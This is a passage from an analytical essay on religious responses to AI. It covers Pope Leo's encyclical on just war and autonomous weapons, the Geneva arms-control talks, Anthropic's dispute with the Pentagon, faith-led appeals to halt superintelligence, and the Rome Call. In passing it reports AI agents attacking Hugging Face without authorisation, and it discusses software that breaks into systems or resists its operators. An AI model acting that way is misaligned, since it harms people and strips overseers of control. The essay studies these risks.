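The just war tradition goes back to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. It permits war only when a legitimate authority wages it for a just cause and as a last resort, with a serious prospect of success and without doing more harm than it prevents. In paragraph 192 of the encyclical, Leo writes that people have too often used this theory "to justify any kind of war" and that it is "now outdated". In the same sentence, he adds that this is "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense" (America, 2026).

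Some news reports omitted the reservation. Gulf News' *Pope urges ‘disarming’ of artificial intelligence in major manifesto* quoted only the second half of the sentence, so a reader could conclude that Leo thinks an invaded country may not fight back. Angelus News kept the reservation but attached it to his complaint that people have misused the theory, whereas in the encyclical it limits what he says about the theory as a whole.

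Leo writes that he is "reaffirming" this view, which has precedents. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council distinguished military action for "the just defense of the people" from attempts to subjugate other nations, according to National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?*. In 2020 Francis wrote that the old criteria had become very difficult to invoke. The theologian Anna Rowlands nonetheless considers the encyclical a significant development in Catholic thinking on war, according to USCCB's *Encyclical*. Earlier Catholic thinkers also used just war theory to defend wars that punished a wrong or recovered stolen territory, whereas Leo allows only defence. He does not say whether "the strictest sense" includes helping an ally or striking first at an enemy who is about to attack, the cases governments argue about most.

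In June 2026 Pope Leo told journalists that just war theory came from centuries when people could not imagine today's destructive weapons. But the Vatican still relies on the theory's rules for conduct during a war. The Holy See appealed to one of them, proportionality, in Geneva six months after the encyclical appeared. Leo therefore appears to have given up the theory as a guide to starting wars, but not altogether.

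The reservation does not exempt autonomous weapons. Paragraph 192 concerns whether a state may fight, and paragraphs 197 to 200 concern how it may fight. Even a country defending itself in the strictest sense must leave lethal decisions to humans.

### Frightened soldiers and ruthless enemies

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the case for autonomous weapons to UN delegates in 2014. He argued that soldiers are afraid, tired and sometimes angry, and that they shoot civilians by mistake. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until someone fires at it before it fires back. It could also compare information from many sensors, and it would never take revenge. Arkin has cited a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. By his argument, if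 machines did better than that, a ban would lead to the deaths of innocent people.

This is a serious argument because it shares Leo's concern for civilians. It assumes only that machines might make fewer fatal mistakes than frightened nineteen-year-old soldiers, not that they are good at moral reasoning. Nobody has published convincing evidence that an autonomous weapon can make fewer such mistakes in a crowded town, where a man with a rifle may be a guard, a hunter or someone trying to surrender. But AI has improved quickly, and if a church based its case on the weapons' poor accuracy, that case could fail within a few years.

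Leo also writes, "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable." This rebuts the view that precise weapons can justify a war, but Arkin does not claim that. The Holy See's point that legality does not settle who may decide to kill is a better reply to him. Catholic ethics has never allowed a wrong act merely because it leads to a better result, so if delegating a killing is wrong in itself, accuracy cannot excuse it.

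Leo does not address the possibility that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians than human crews. If human crews would kill 100 bystanders in a battle and machines would kill 50, his criteria would conflict, because giving people time to judge would lead to 50 more civilian deaths. He would have to argue that keeping the decision with a person was worth those deaths, or show that such a choice will never arise, but he does neither.

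An army could avoid part of the conflict by using software only to stop strikes, such as when it detects a hospital or a crowd, while a person still makes every decision to fire. The four steps do not forbid this, since a machine that prevents an attack does not decide to kill anyone. This approach would not provide every advantage that Arkin expects, but it would help prevent soldiers' worst mistakes.

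Another objection is that restraint favours aggressors, much as Arthur Mensch of Mistral argued about Europe. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is valuable. The Holy See says that controls must keep working even when communications deteriorate. A drone that lost contact before anyone had approved its target would presumably have to abandon the attack, which is a heavy demand on the weaker army.

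In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) describes being torn between his faith and his profession over military AI. Leo's answer to people in that position is a shared framework that binds everyone, but it would help them, and Mensch, only once it exists and an aggressor obeys it. Ukraine's behaviour shows that an invaded country can want common rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2026, while Russia obstructed the talks. But supporting a rule that would also bind Russia is very different from giving up the weapons unilaterally.

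### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Holy See is a party to the convention, which gives it more standing in these talks than it has in the General Assembly, where it is an observer.

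The Holy See took part from the first informal meeting in May 2014. There, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who later helped the organisers of the Rome Declaration, warned against putting a machine "in the position of deciding over life and death" (Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014)). He said the Holy See had raised similar concerns about drones the year before.

Other religious groups joined the campaign early. Later in 2014, the Dutch peace group PAX and the Catholic movement Pax Christi International published an interfaith declaration in which dozens of religious leaders asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of more than 350 mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, has also called for a ban and published a guide to help its members campaign for one. Pax Christi belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had 180 member organisations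 in 2021. Catholic Review reported that year that Pax Christi's representative Jonathan Frerichs said many groups agree that nobody can outsource such decisions to a machine, and that the Holy See "has said it as well as anybody". These appeals use almost the same moral argument as the Vatican, which helps explain why so many different groups could support them.

The convention's members review it about every five years. Before the review in December 2021, most states wanted some limit on autonomous weapons, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia were among those that resisted, according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021). A group of government experts continued the discussions. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero called the group's draft text a valuable foundation (*Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, 2024) and repeated Francis's call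 for a ban (Watkins, *Holy See*, 2024). In New York, the Holy See welcomed Guterres's recommendation that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In a UN debate on AI in 2025, it asked for a moratorium, or temporary halt (Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI*).

By the autumn of 2026 a deal looked possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the experts' draft reflected areas where states had converged. The group approved its final report on 3 September but did not decide whether any rules should be binding. In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed to start them. On 30 October Leo urged the governments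 about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps" towards a prohibition, according to Europa Press's *El Papa León XIV pide a los Estados "pasos concretos"*.

At the review conference, which opened on 16 November, the Holy See asked for a binding agreement, a moratorium until one was reached, and a clear ban on systems that select human beings as targets or that would foreseeably cause incidental casualties. The clause on incidental casualties is broad enough that it might outlaw weapons that target vehicles anywhere near a road that civilians use, though systems that shoot down missiles over open sea would probably remain legal. The Red Cross also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, as well as those that behave unpredictably, but it would only restrict the others.

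The conference ended before dawn on 21 November without a decision to negotiate a treaty. The parties agreed instead that the experts should spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Russia's procedural objections had already forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but granted that people could see the glass as half empty (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

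The second view seems fairer. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, a procedure that will not have changed by 2028, so any one of them can block an agreement. The Holy See formally has the same veto as Russia, but a veto is useful only to a state that prefers no rule.

States that want a treaty could adopt one by majority outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The Holy See joined both treaties and helped lead the talks on cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not bind the countries that make most autonomous weapons, though it might make the weapons less respectable and discourage some buyers. WFTV's *Killer drones face a reckoning as UN conference of nations considers rules* reported that campaigners also point to the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that governments can act in time. But armies could easily do without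 blinding lasers, whereas several now regard autonomous drones as essential.

Leo did not consider a treaty sufficient. In late November he told the Vatican's office for interreligious dialogue that complete disarmament also requires a change in people's hearts and minds, according to Diario Huarpe's *León XIV advirtió sobre la IA militarizada y las guerras*.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose co-founder later spoke at the encyclical's launch, refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop working with the company. Anthropic sued the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, on 9 March, bringing the question of who may limit military AI before an American court.

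Four days later, fourteen Catholic theologians, philosophers and ethicists filed a brief in support of Anthropic. OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown* reports that they told the court the company had acted as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen" and was no threat to the American supply chain. Santa Clara University's *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown* reports their argument that lethal autonomous weapons "problematically obscure human agency" and shift responsibility from people to machines. Brian Patrick Green, who directs the university's work on technology ethics, was one of the fourteen. The scholars drew on Church teaching but spoke for themselves, not the Vatican.

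The scholars' reasons differed from the company's. Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. Better engineering could remove that objection, but the scholars' argument about agency would still apply to a fully reliable weapon. Both arguments led to the same refusal in March 2026. If the models become reliable enough, however, Anthropic could change its policy without contradicting Amodei's statement, and the scholars would then have to oppose the company they had defended.

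The government's supporters can reply that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights. Leo's teaching partly supports this reply, since he objects to private companies holding more power than states. But he also wants people to be accountable at every stage, including the engineers and executives who build a system. A company that refuses to build what it thinks immoral is exercising that responsibility, as is a doctor who refuses to take part in an execution. The government can still ask another company, so the refusal does more to keep Anthropic out of work it thinks immoral than to protect people on the battlefield.

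## Religious arguments for and against slowing AI

The scholars who backed Anthropic opposed using AI to kill without a human decision. Other religious leaders want governments to ban superintelligent AI, whatever its intended use. Many believers oppose a slowdown, some because they expect AI to heal the sick and some because they distrust whoever would enforce the rules.

### Three appeals in 2025

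On 21 May 2025 two American evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter about AI. Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration and Moore had served on the evangelical board of his first campaign, as Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The ministers wanted rapid work on AI for medicine and other practical uses, but they opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They suggested that Trump convene a council that included ethicists and people of faith to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

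About thirty people have now signed the letter, including Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. The letter was a warning, but the ministers also rejected a slowdown. According to the full text, the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" and thought America had to win the race: "There is no alternative. We must win." They did not say what America should do if the quickest way to win were to build the kind of machine they opposed, which several leading companies in the race openly say they want to build.

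In November 2025, 43 faith leaders sent Congress a letter asking lawmakers not to override state AI laws, according to *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*.

The second appeal came from Rome in September 2025, at the World Meeting on Human Fraternity. Its drafters met at the Vatican, and they included Paolo Benanti, a moral philosopher who had advised Pope Francis on AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a member of the group recalled in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025). They addressed *Fraternity in the age of AI* to Pope Leo, world leaders and "all People of Good Will", and described themselves as an independent roundtable. The appeal is therefore a request to the pope and carries no papal authority. Its main red lines are these:

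- Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public has clearly consented.
- AI systems must never make life-or-death decisions, whether in war, policing, border control, healthcare or the courts.
- AI must not receive legal personhood or rights.
- Companies and countries must avoid an irresponsible race towards ever more powerful AI.

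The drafters asked for a binding treaty to set these limits and an independent institution to enforce them. Francis had asked for a treaty in his peace message without saying who would enforce it, so this went further. Some of the red lines need more work. For example, an implanted defibrillator already decides when to shock a failing heart without consulting a doctor, and a more intelligent version would seem to break the rule on healthcare.

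The third appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, came out on 22 October. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, organised it. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names three religious signatories: Benanti, Moore and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Kim and Moore also signed the joint Christian and Jewish statement in Rome, dated the next day. By July 2026 the institute had collected more than 71,000 signatures.

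The two conditions are almost the same as those in the fraternity appeal because Benanti and Bengio had a part in both. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, signed the Rome text. "We really need moral leadership on this issue," he told Religion News Service there. His institute had also shared the evangelical letter with journalists in May. The signers may be sincere, but with this much overlap, the three appeals don't show separate traditions reaching the same conclusion independently.

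The prohibition depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute has worded in two ways. Its announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the page that people sign, defines it as AI that can do so at "essentially all" of them. A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and law but could not teach a primary-school class might meet the first definition but not the second, and a company would argue for the second.

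Stuart Russell, another signer, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is fair if the conditions can eventually be met; otherwise the proposal amounts to a permanent ban. But nobody has said who would declare that scientists agree, or how large a dissenting minority would prevent that declaration.

### Why some believers want to wait

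Kim argues from humility about what people can control. He said a race to superintelligence without "morally informed parameters" could undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering, and he warned against building "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Someone can accept this argument without thinking disaster is likely, because a company that does not know how its system will behave has a reason to wait if nobody could undo the result.

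However, humility alone is not a sufficient reason to slow AI, because it would also have ruled out the first heart transplants. Those surgeons did not know what would happen either, and few Christians now wish they had stopped. But they risked one consenting patient at a time and could learn from each failure, whereas a mistake with superintelligence might affect everyone at once and leave no one to learn from it. The argument from humility therefore depends on the danger being both very widespread and irreversible.

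The fraternity appeal also says that today's choices will "fundamentally shape the world we leave to future generations". It does not develop the point, but the point supports its case. People born in 2100 will have a cure for dementia whether researchers find it in 2030 or 2035, but nobody will be born then if humanity has died out. People who are ill now lose the most from a delay. Christians accept both a duty to future generations, which therefore favours waiting, and a duty to the present sick, which often favours speed.

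Another religious argument for slowing AI is that people should not build a rival to God. Perrigo asked what space a god-like machine would leave for God himself. Most Christian theologians would say that the question misunderstands God, who in their view created and sustains everything and is not simply the most intelligent being in it. A machine could outthink every human and still be a created thing. They worry about how people would treat it. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican warned that AI may be more seductive than older idols, which "have mouths but do not speak", because AI at least appears to speak.

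The idolatry argument fits awkwardly with the fear of losing control. The biblical prophets mocked idols because they could do nothing, and the Vatican likewise calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity". Safety researchers, however, fear a machine that can do a great deal. A Christian could believe that AI is a powerless idol which governments need not hurry to restrain, as long as nobody worships it. The argument supports a ban only if people who revere a machine will also give it power that they cannot easily take back.

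The fear of a rival to humanity supports a ban more directly. Benanti, in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, argues that people have a moral duty to keep AI from ever becoming humanity's master. The fraternity appeal similarly asks that AI never make people "redundant, disenfranchised, devalued or replaceable". Even a kind and reliable superintelligence might do that, because if it governed and taught better than any human, people could be safe and comfortable but have very little left to decide.

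Moore and Rodriguez made a similar point, but overstated it, when they told Trump that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. In Genesis, Adam tends a garden before he sins, but painful toil comes as a punishment, and many believers hope for a paradise without that toil.

The October statement would prohibit superintelligence only until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public wanted it. People might still become redundant after that, so the wording should trouble anyone who objects to a rival to humanity. Moore called superintelligent machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous, which suggests that he would oppose even safe ones. Kim's stated objection is to machines that nobody can control. Both signed the statement, but they might disagree about whether to build superintelligence once those conditions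 were met.

### After the laboratories' own warnings

In September 2026 the people building AI began asking for a slowdown themselves. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". The Christian broadcaster CBN put the phrase in a headline on 14 September (CBN News, *'Gambling with Our Lives'*, 2026). Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed.

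Catholic experts mostly welcomed this. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes a chatbot trained on Church teaching, called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue", as Gina Christian (2026) reported in *Experts*. Brian Patrick Green, who had signed the brief supporting Anthropic and belongs to a Vatican working group on AI ethics, said the people closest to the technology know best what it can do and others should respect their judgement. Leo held a similar position. He had already called a slower pace a form of care, and later that month he told reporters to take the experts seriously.

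One difficulty with Green's advice is that the people closest to a technology, who usually know most about it, also have money and reputations at stake. Gavin Merrifield, who runs the British group Christians in Science, said in Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* that he was "a little cynical" about companies becoming cautious just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. The American magazine National Review, which is not a religious publication, similarly suspected that Amodei and Altman would benefit if government regulation entrenched their companies at the top of the industry.

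Suspicion of this kind is reasonable towards a chief executive but less so towards Coxon, whose resignation was unlikely to raise the value of the company's shares. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies also signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. Some of them presumably own shares and could lose money in a slowdown. Merrifield himself pointed out that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for years, and doubts about Altman's motives do not count against them.

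Other British Christians doubted the danger of extinction. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought that talk of it "seems overblown", though he expected powerful AI agents to be able to do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. The Vatican ranks the risks in nearly the same way in *Antiqua et Nova*, with misuse first and extinction a distant second.

David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, went further and called the inevitability of superintelligence a "myth" that depends on a materialist worldview. He also argued that robots need electricity and people do not, and that rival superintelligent factions would probably destroy one another. Neither argument is very reassuring. People lived without electricity for millennia, but there were far fewer of them, and a modern city would soon run short of clean water and food without it. A war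 between superintelligent factions could also kill many bystanders.

The minister and astrophysicist David Wilkinson took a middle position. He said that people since Babel have used technology to seek fame, fortune and security outside God. He also said that hype now comes from companies promising utopia and from politicians and media afraid of Armageddon. His advice was "to tread carefully". None of the people Evangelicals Now interviewed wanted Christians simply to reject AI.

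### The religious case for carrying on

Christians have an old argument for invention. God creates, and people bear God's image, so people who make useful things are doing what God made them to do. Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who promoted experimental science, thought that science could repair part of what humanity lost when Adam fell. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes his phrase for the aim of knowledge, "the relief of man's estate", and contrasts this "Promethean" humanism with the Church's, which emphasises human limits. It also cites Amodei's hope that AI could speed up medicine enough to let most people alive today live as long as they want.

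A pope who gave thanks for medicine, as Francis did, cannot object to relieving suffering. The two kinds of humanism disagree about death. Catholics hold that eternal life is a gift from God and that people who seek it through technology will be disappointed, perhaps after doing harm. Palladium writes that Leo, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, sees in this ambition the serpent's promise to Eve, "ye shall be as gods". But a doctor who wants to cure leukaemia has no such ambition, and if a slowdown delays the cure by three years, some children who would have lived will die. Anyone who argues for the slowdown on Christian grounds should be able to justify the delay to those children's parents.

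The ministers who wrote to Trump gave a practical version of this argument. They pointed to the hospitals and universities that Christian scientists and teachers founded around the world, and called themselves "pro-science" and in favour of economic prosperity. Steele Billings, president of Gloo AI, which sells AI products to churches, says Christians must not be mere spectators of AI, according to Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia*. Billings has a commercial interest in saying so, but Kim, who has no AI company, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI will not serve human flourishing by itself and that "we must shape AI before it shapes us" (Kim (2026), in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*).

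DeLashmutt (2026), in *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, grants that fears about AI in Europe and North America are justified but argues that resistance can be a luxury for institutions with fewer inherited resources. Banning chatbots does much more harm to students at a poor seminary, which may have only two overworked teachers and a shelf of old commentaries, than to students at a rich one with a library and professors.

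This is a strong reason to let people use existing AI, but a weaker reason to build superintelligence, because the students in the poor seminary need a cheap, reliable version of today's tools. A rule that stopped only the most advanced development would still let them use those tools. It would hurt the poor mainly if older models become cheap because new frontier models are released, which is plausible, since companies often cut the price of a model once they have a better one to sell.

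Other opponents of a slowdown fear the power that would enforce it. National Review objected to giving the federal government control, and the kind of treaty body the fraternity appeal requests would need to reach further. To stop anyone anywhere from building superintelligence, inspectors would have to know what happens inside the world's large data centres and be able to shut them down. An official with that authority could use it against a political opponent or a disfavoured church.

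Christians have particular reasons to take this seriously. Pope Francis warned that the thirst for power tempts everyone, and that applies to inspectors as well as programmers. The principle of subsidiarity also counts against moving any decision to a higher authority than necessary.

But power would still become concentrated without the inspectors. Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins", and a government or company that won in that sense would have more power than any inspectorate and fewer rules about how to use it. The treaty's supporters would do better to address the objection in its design, for example by limiting inspections to the largest computing sites, letting accused companies appeal to a court, and making the powers lapse unless governments renewed them. Such a body would still be dangerous, as tax authorities and police forces are.

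Another objection is that priests and pastors are not competent to judge AI. Leo has admitted that the Church has no technical answers, and a degree in theology does not help anyone estimate whether a model will deceive its operators. But this objection would also disqualify clergy from opposing a slowdown, since the claim that America would lose to China depends on facts about chips and engineers that most pastors know equally little about. Clergy can reasonably rely on specialists to estimate the risk, then say whether it is right to impose it on people who never agreed to it. However, specialists disagree, and clergy without technical training will be tempted to believe the ones whose language most resembles preaching.

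### End-times preaching

Some preachers instead treat AI as a sign that the end of the world is near. In October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article, also published by Mint as *AI has a god problem*, described a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson started from the Book of Revelation and told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". He has preached for roughly 50 years and says he hears more anxiety about AI than about wars or the economy. One small church cannot show how common such sermons are.

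Hutchinson believes that Christ will take believers up to heaven in the rapture, and that a time of great suffering called the tribulation will follow. Many Christians who read the Bible this way expect a tyrant to rule the world then. Revelation 13 describes a beast whose subjects cannot buy or sell without its mark, so face recognition and digital payments remind people of that passage. Hutchinson told his congregation that AI surveillance would be formidable in such an apocalypse. Most Christians, including Catholics, do not read Revelation as a timetable, and many scholars think its author had the Roman Empire in mind.

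A belief like this can lead to resignation. If God has foretold the tribulation, no law can prevent it, and a believer who expects to be gone by then has less to fear from it. Hutchinson said that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me", but that it bothers him for people who are not ready. He agrees with Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead, and he hopes AI will find amazing cures. He responds mainly by warning people to prepare their souls.

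The same belief can also move people to act. Hutchinson's concern for those who are not ready gives him a reason to preach harder, and another pastor could decide that Christians must refuse any system that resembles the mark of the beast, starting with the cameras on their own streets. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told the newspaper that churches are very good at giving frightened people a way to campaign for their idea of the common good. But such activists would be uncertain allies for the fraternity appeal, because someone who expects the final tyrant to rule the whole world may see an international AI authority as the start of that rule.

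Hutchinson's prophecy of the tribulation does not depend on what Congress does. Williams's 70% forecast assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so he was also telling people how to lower the risk. Hubinger's estimate covers one decade, so people will know if that decade passes without the worst happening, and good results in safety tests could lead him to lower the estimate sooner. Such results would probably not change Hutchinson's reading of Revelation. He said that when experts predict doom, people conclude that "the preacher must have been right". If the experts became optimistic, a preacher could still quote the biblical warning about people who say "peace and safety" just before sudden destruction.

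In the secular forecast, extinction is the end of everything people value, whereas Hutchinson expects God's victory to follow the terrible period. A Christian can believe in that victory and still try to prevent a catastrophe, as the Southern Baptist resolution of 2023 shows.

### The charge that superintelligence is a religion

Sceptics often reply that the AI researchers are the ones with a religion, and they have a point. In *Building God, Fearing Doom*, Woodward (2026) describes a "theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley, where some people expect AI to overcome death and others expect it to end civilisation. Perrigo recalls that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, encouraged colleagues to chant "feel the AGI" at company gatherings. According to Mint's *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI*, a small spiritual collective called Theta Noir awaits a godlike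 superintelligence that will grant humanity "the great upgrade".

Whether people in Silicon Valley hold religious beliefs about AI does not settle whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. People can hold a true belief for bad reasons, and an engineer with such beliefs may still have built something that works. There is also some evidence for the concern about control that does not depend on anyone's religious hopes. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation, though this was far from an extinction event.

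The charge is a fair objection to one kind of evidence, researchers' personal expectations of catastrophe. Researchers who share these expectations are asking others to trust their judgement, and people who work and socialise with others who hold the same belief tend to become surer of it than the facts warrant. A careful reader might give Hubinger's 10% less weight for that reason, but should then also give less weight to the confidence of people in the same offices who expect AI to end disease. Experiments and incidents should not lose weight in this way, because outsiders can examine them.

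It is strange for a Christian to dismiss an idea because it resembles a religion. If that resemblance made an idea false, atheists would have a very good argument against Christianity. Watts's complaint is more defensible, because he thinks that confidence in superintelligence rests on materialism, which he considers a false philosophy. But even if materialism were false and no machine could ever have a mind, software without a mind might still break into computers and resist its operators.

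Altman raised a more practical worry in a post, quoted by Mint, that distanced his company from a rival. He wrote that he was uneasy when people gave AI models "religious force" or let a model's judgement replace their own, and he considered this a safety problem. Here he agrees with the Vatican's warning about idols. Someone who treats a chatbot as an oracle is unlikely to notice when it is wrong, or to want it switched off.

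### What the two sides dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of extinction and how much harm the delay would do. As a rough illustration, if a slowdown postponed medical advances by two years, and those advances would have saved a million lives a year, two million more people would die. There are about eight billion people, so on a simple count of lives the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 4,000.

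| Chance of extinction without a slowdown | Share of that risk the slowdown removes | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, close to Hubinger's figure | one hundredth | 8 million | 2 million |
| 1 in a million, an invented sceptic's figure | all of it | 8,000 | 2 million |

Someone who agrees with Hubinger should support even a clumsy slowdown, while someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely should oppose one even if it were perfectly executed. Scripture does not settle their disagreement because it gives no probability of extinction. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would greatly strengthen the case for delay, and the possibility that a slowdown makes things worse by putting a more reckless country ahead. Some Christians would reject the calculation entirely, because they think multiplying a small probability by eight billion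 people does not reduce their duty to the sick person in front of them.

How much delay would harm the sick depends on which AI the cures require. Moore wants rapid progress on tools that cure disease and thinks superintelligence is "completely unnecessary" for it. If he is right, prohibiting only superintelligence would do the sick very little harm, and most of the two million deaths in the example would not occur. If the hardest diseases can be cured only with systems far more capable than any scientist, which is closer to Amodei's hope, the prohibition would do all the harm the example describes. This is a question about biology and computing, and the ministers who wrote to Trump assumed an answer without defending it.

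Trust in governments is harder to quantify. In Britain, 70 members of both Houses of Parliament, from several parties, have asked the prime minister to adopt a bill on superintelligence and lead efforts towards an international prohibition. They must believe that states, including China, would keep such an agreement or that others could catch them breaking it. Hutchinson fears what a government could do with AI but still wants America to stay ahead, so he must trust the American government with powers he would not want China's to have. The fraternity appeal would require trust in an inspectorate that nobody has yet set up.

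## Faith leaders working with AI companies

Some religious leaders would rather work with the companies that build AI than wait for a treaty or an inspection body. Baroness Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later became a British minister, said in May 2026 that "regulation can't keep up with this", according to The Indian Express' *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*. She wants religious leaders to talk directly to AI executives because she believes most of them want to do the right thing.

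Shields and Dana Humaid Al Marzouqi, who runs the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, argue that a company cannot build a chatbot without giving it values. If a woman asks whether to forgive a brother who stole from her, the company has already influenced the answer by choosing which kinds of reply to reward in training. Shields and Al Marzouqi say that technical processes alone should not settle such choices, and that developers should draw on the moral reasoning religions have developed over centuries.

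They were replying to the psychologist David DeSteno, who had argued that religion improves people through physical rituals such as fasting and communal prayer, which a machine cannot take part in. They concede that nobody can make a chatbot virtuous in the way spiritual practice changes a monk. Their argument gives companies a good reason to ask religious leaders for advice, but no reason to follow advice that would cost them money.

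### The Minerva Dialogues

The oldest of these contacts is the Minerva Dialogues, private meetings in Rome that began about 2016. Executives, engineers and scientists talk with theologians, philosophers and Vatican officials, usually once a year. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has attended. The participants make no public pledges, so there is nothing to enforce. Because the meetings are private, executives can admit doubts they would not express in front of shareholders, but outsiders cannot check whether they acted on them.

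Francis received participants in the dialogues on 27 March 2023. Nine months later, he reused parts of his speech to them in his peace message, including its warning against judging people by data alone. That message is therefore the clearest public trace of the dialogues, though it does not record what the executives did in response to his speech.

### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Rome Call produced a public text with companies' names on it. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia signed it for the Pontifical Academy for Life on 28 February 2020, together with senior executives of Microsoft and IBM, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister. They agreed on six principles:

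- **Transparency:** people should be able to understand how an AI system reaches its results.
- **Inclusion:** the technology should serve everyone's needs.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and use it must answer for it.
- **Impartiality:** developers should not create or follow bias.
- **Reliability:** systems should work dependably.
- **Security and privacy:** systems should protect their users and their users' data.

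In January 2023 Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who leads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed the Call. The technology company Cisco and Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed in April 2024. Leaders of Asian religions joined that July in Hiroshima, which the organisers chose because an atomic bomb had destroyed it. The participants also received an addendum on generative AI, a technology the first signers had not had in mind in 2020. By then religious support for the Call had grown much faster than corporate support, and its best-known company signers were still Microsoft, IBM and Cisco.

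The Rome Call has no inspectors, complaints procedure or penalties. A signer that breaks a principle risks only embarrassment, and the principles are broad enough that most companies could claim to follow them already.

Facial recognition shows how hard it is to tell whether the Rome Call has any effect. The signers named it as a technology that needed new regulation. Less than four months later, in June 2020, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police until there was a national law. The protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd explain these decisions much better than the Call does. IBM's chief executive announced the company's decision in a letter to Congress about racial justice and police reform, and Amazon, which had not signed the Call, suspended police use of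 its own software the same week.

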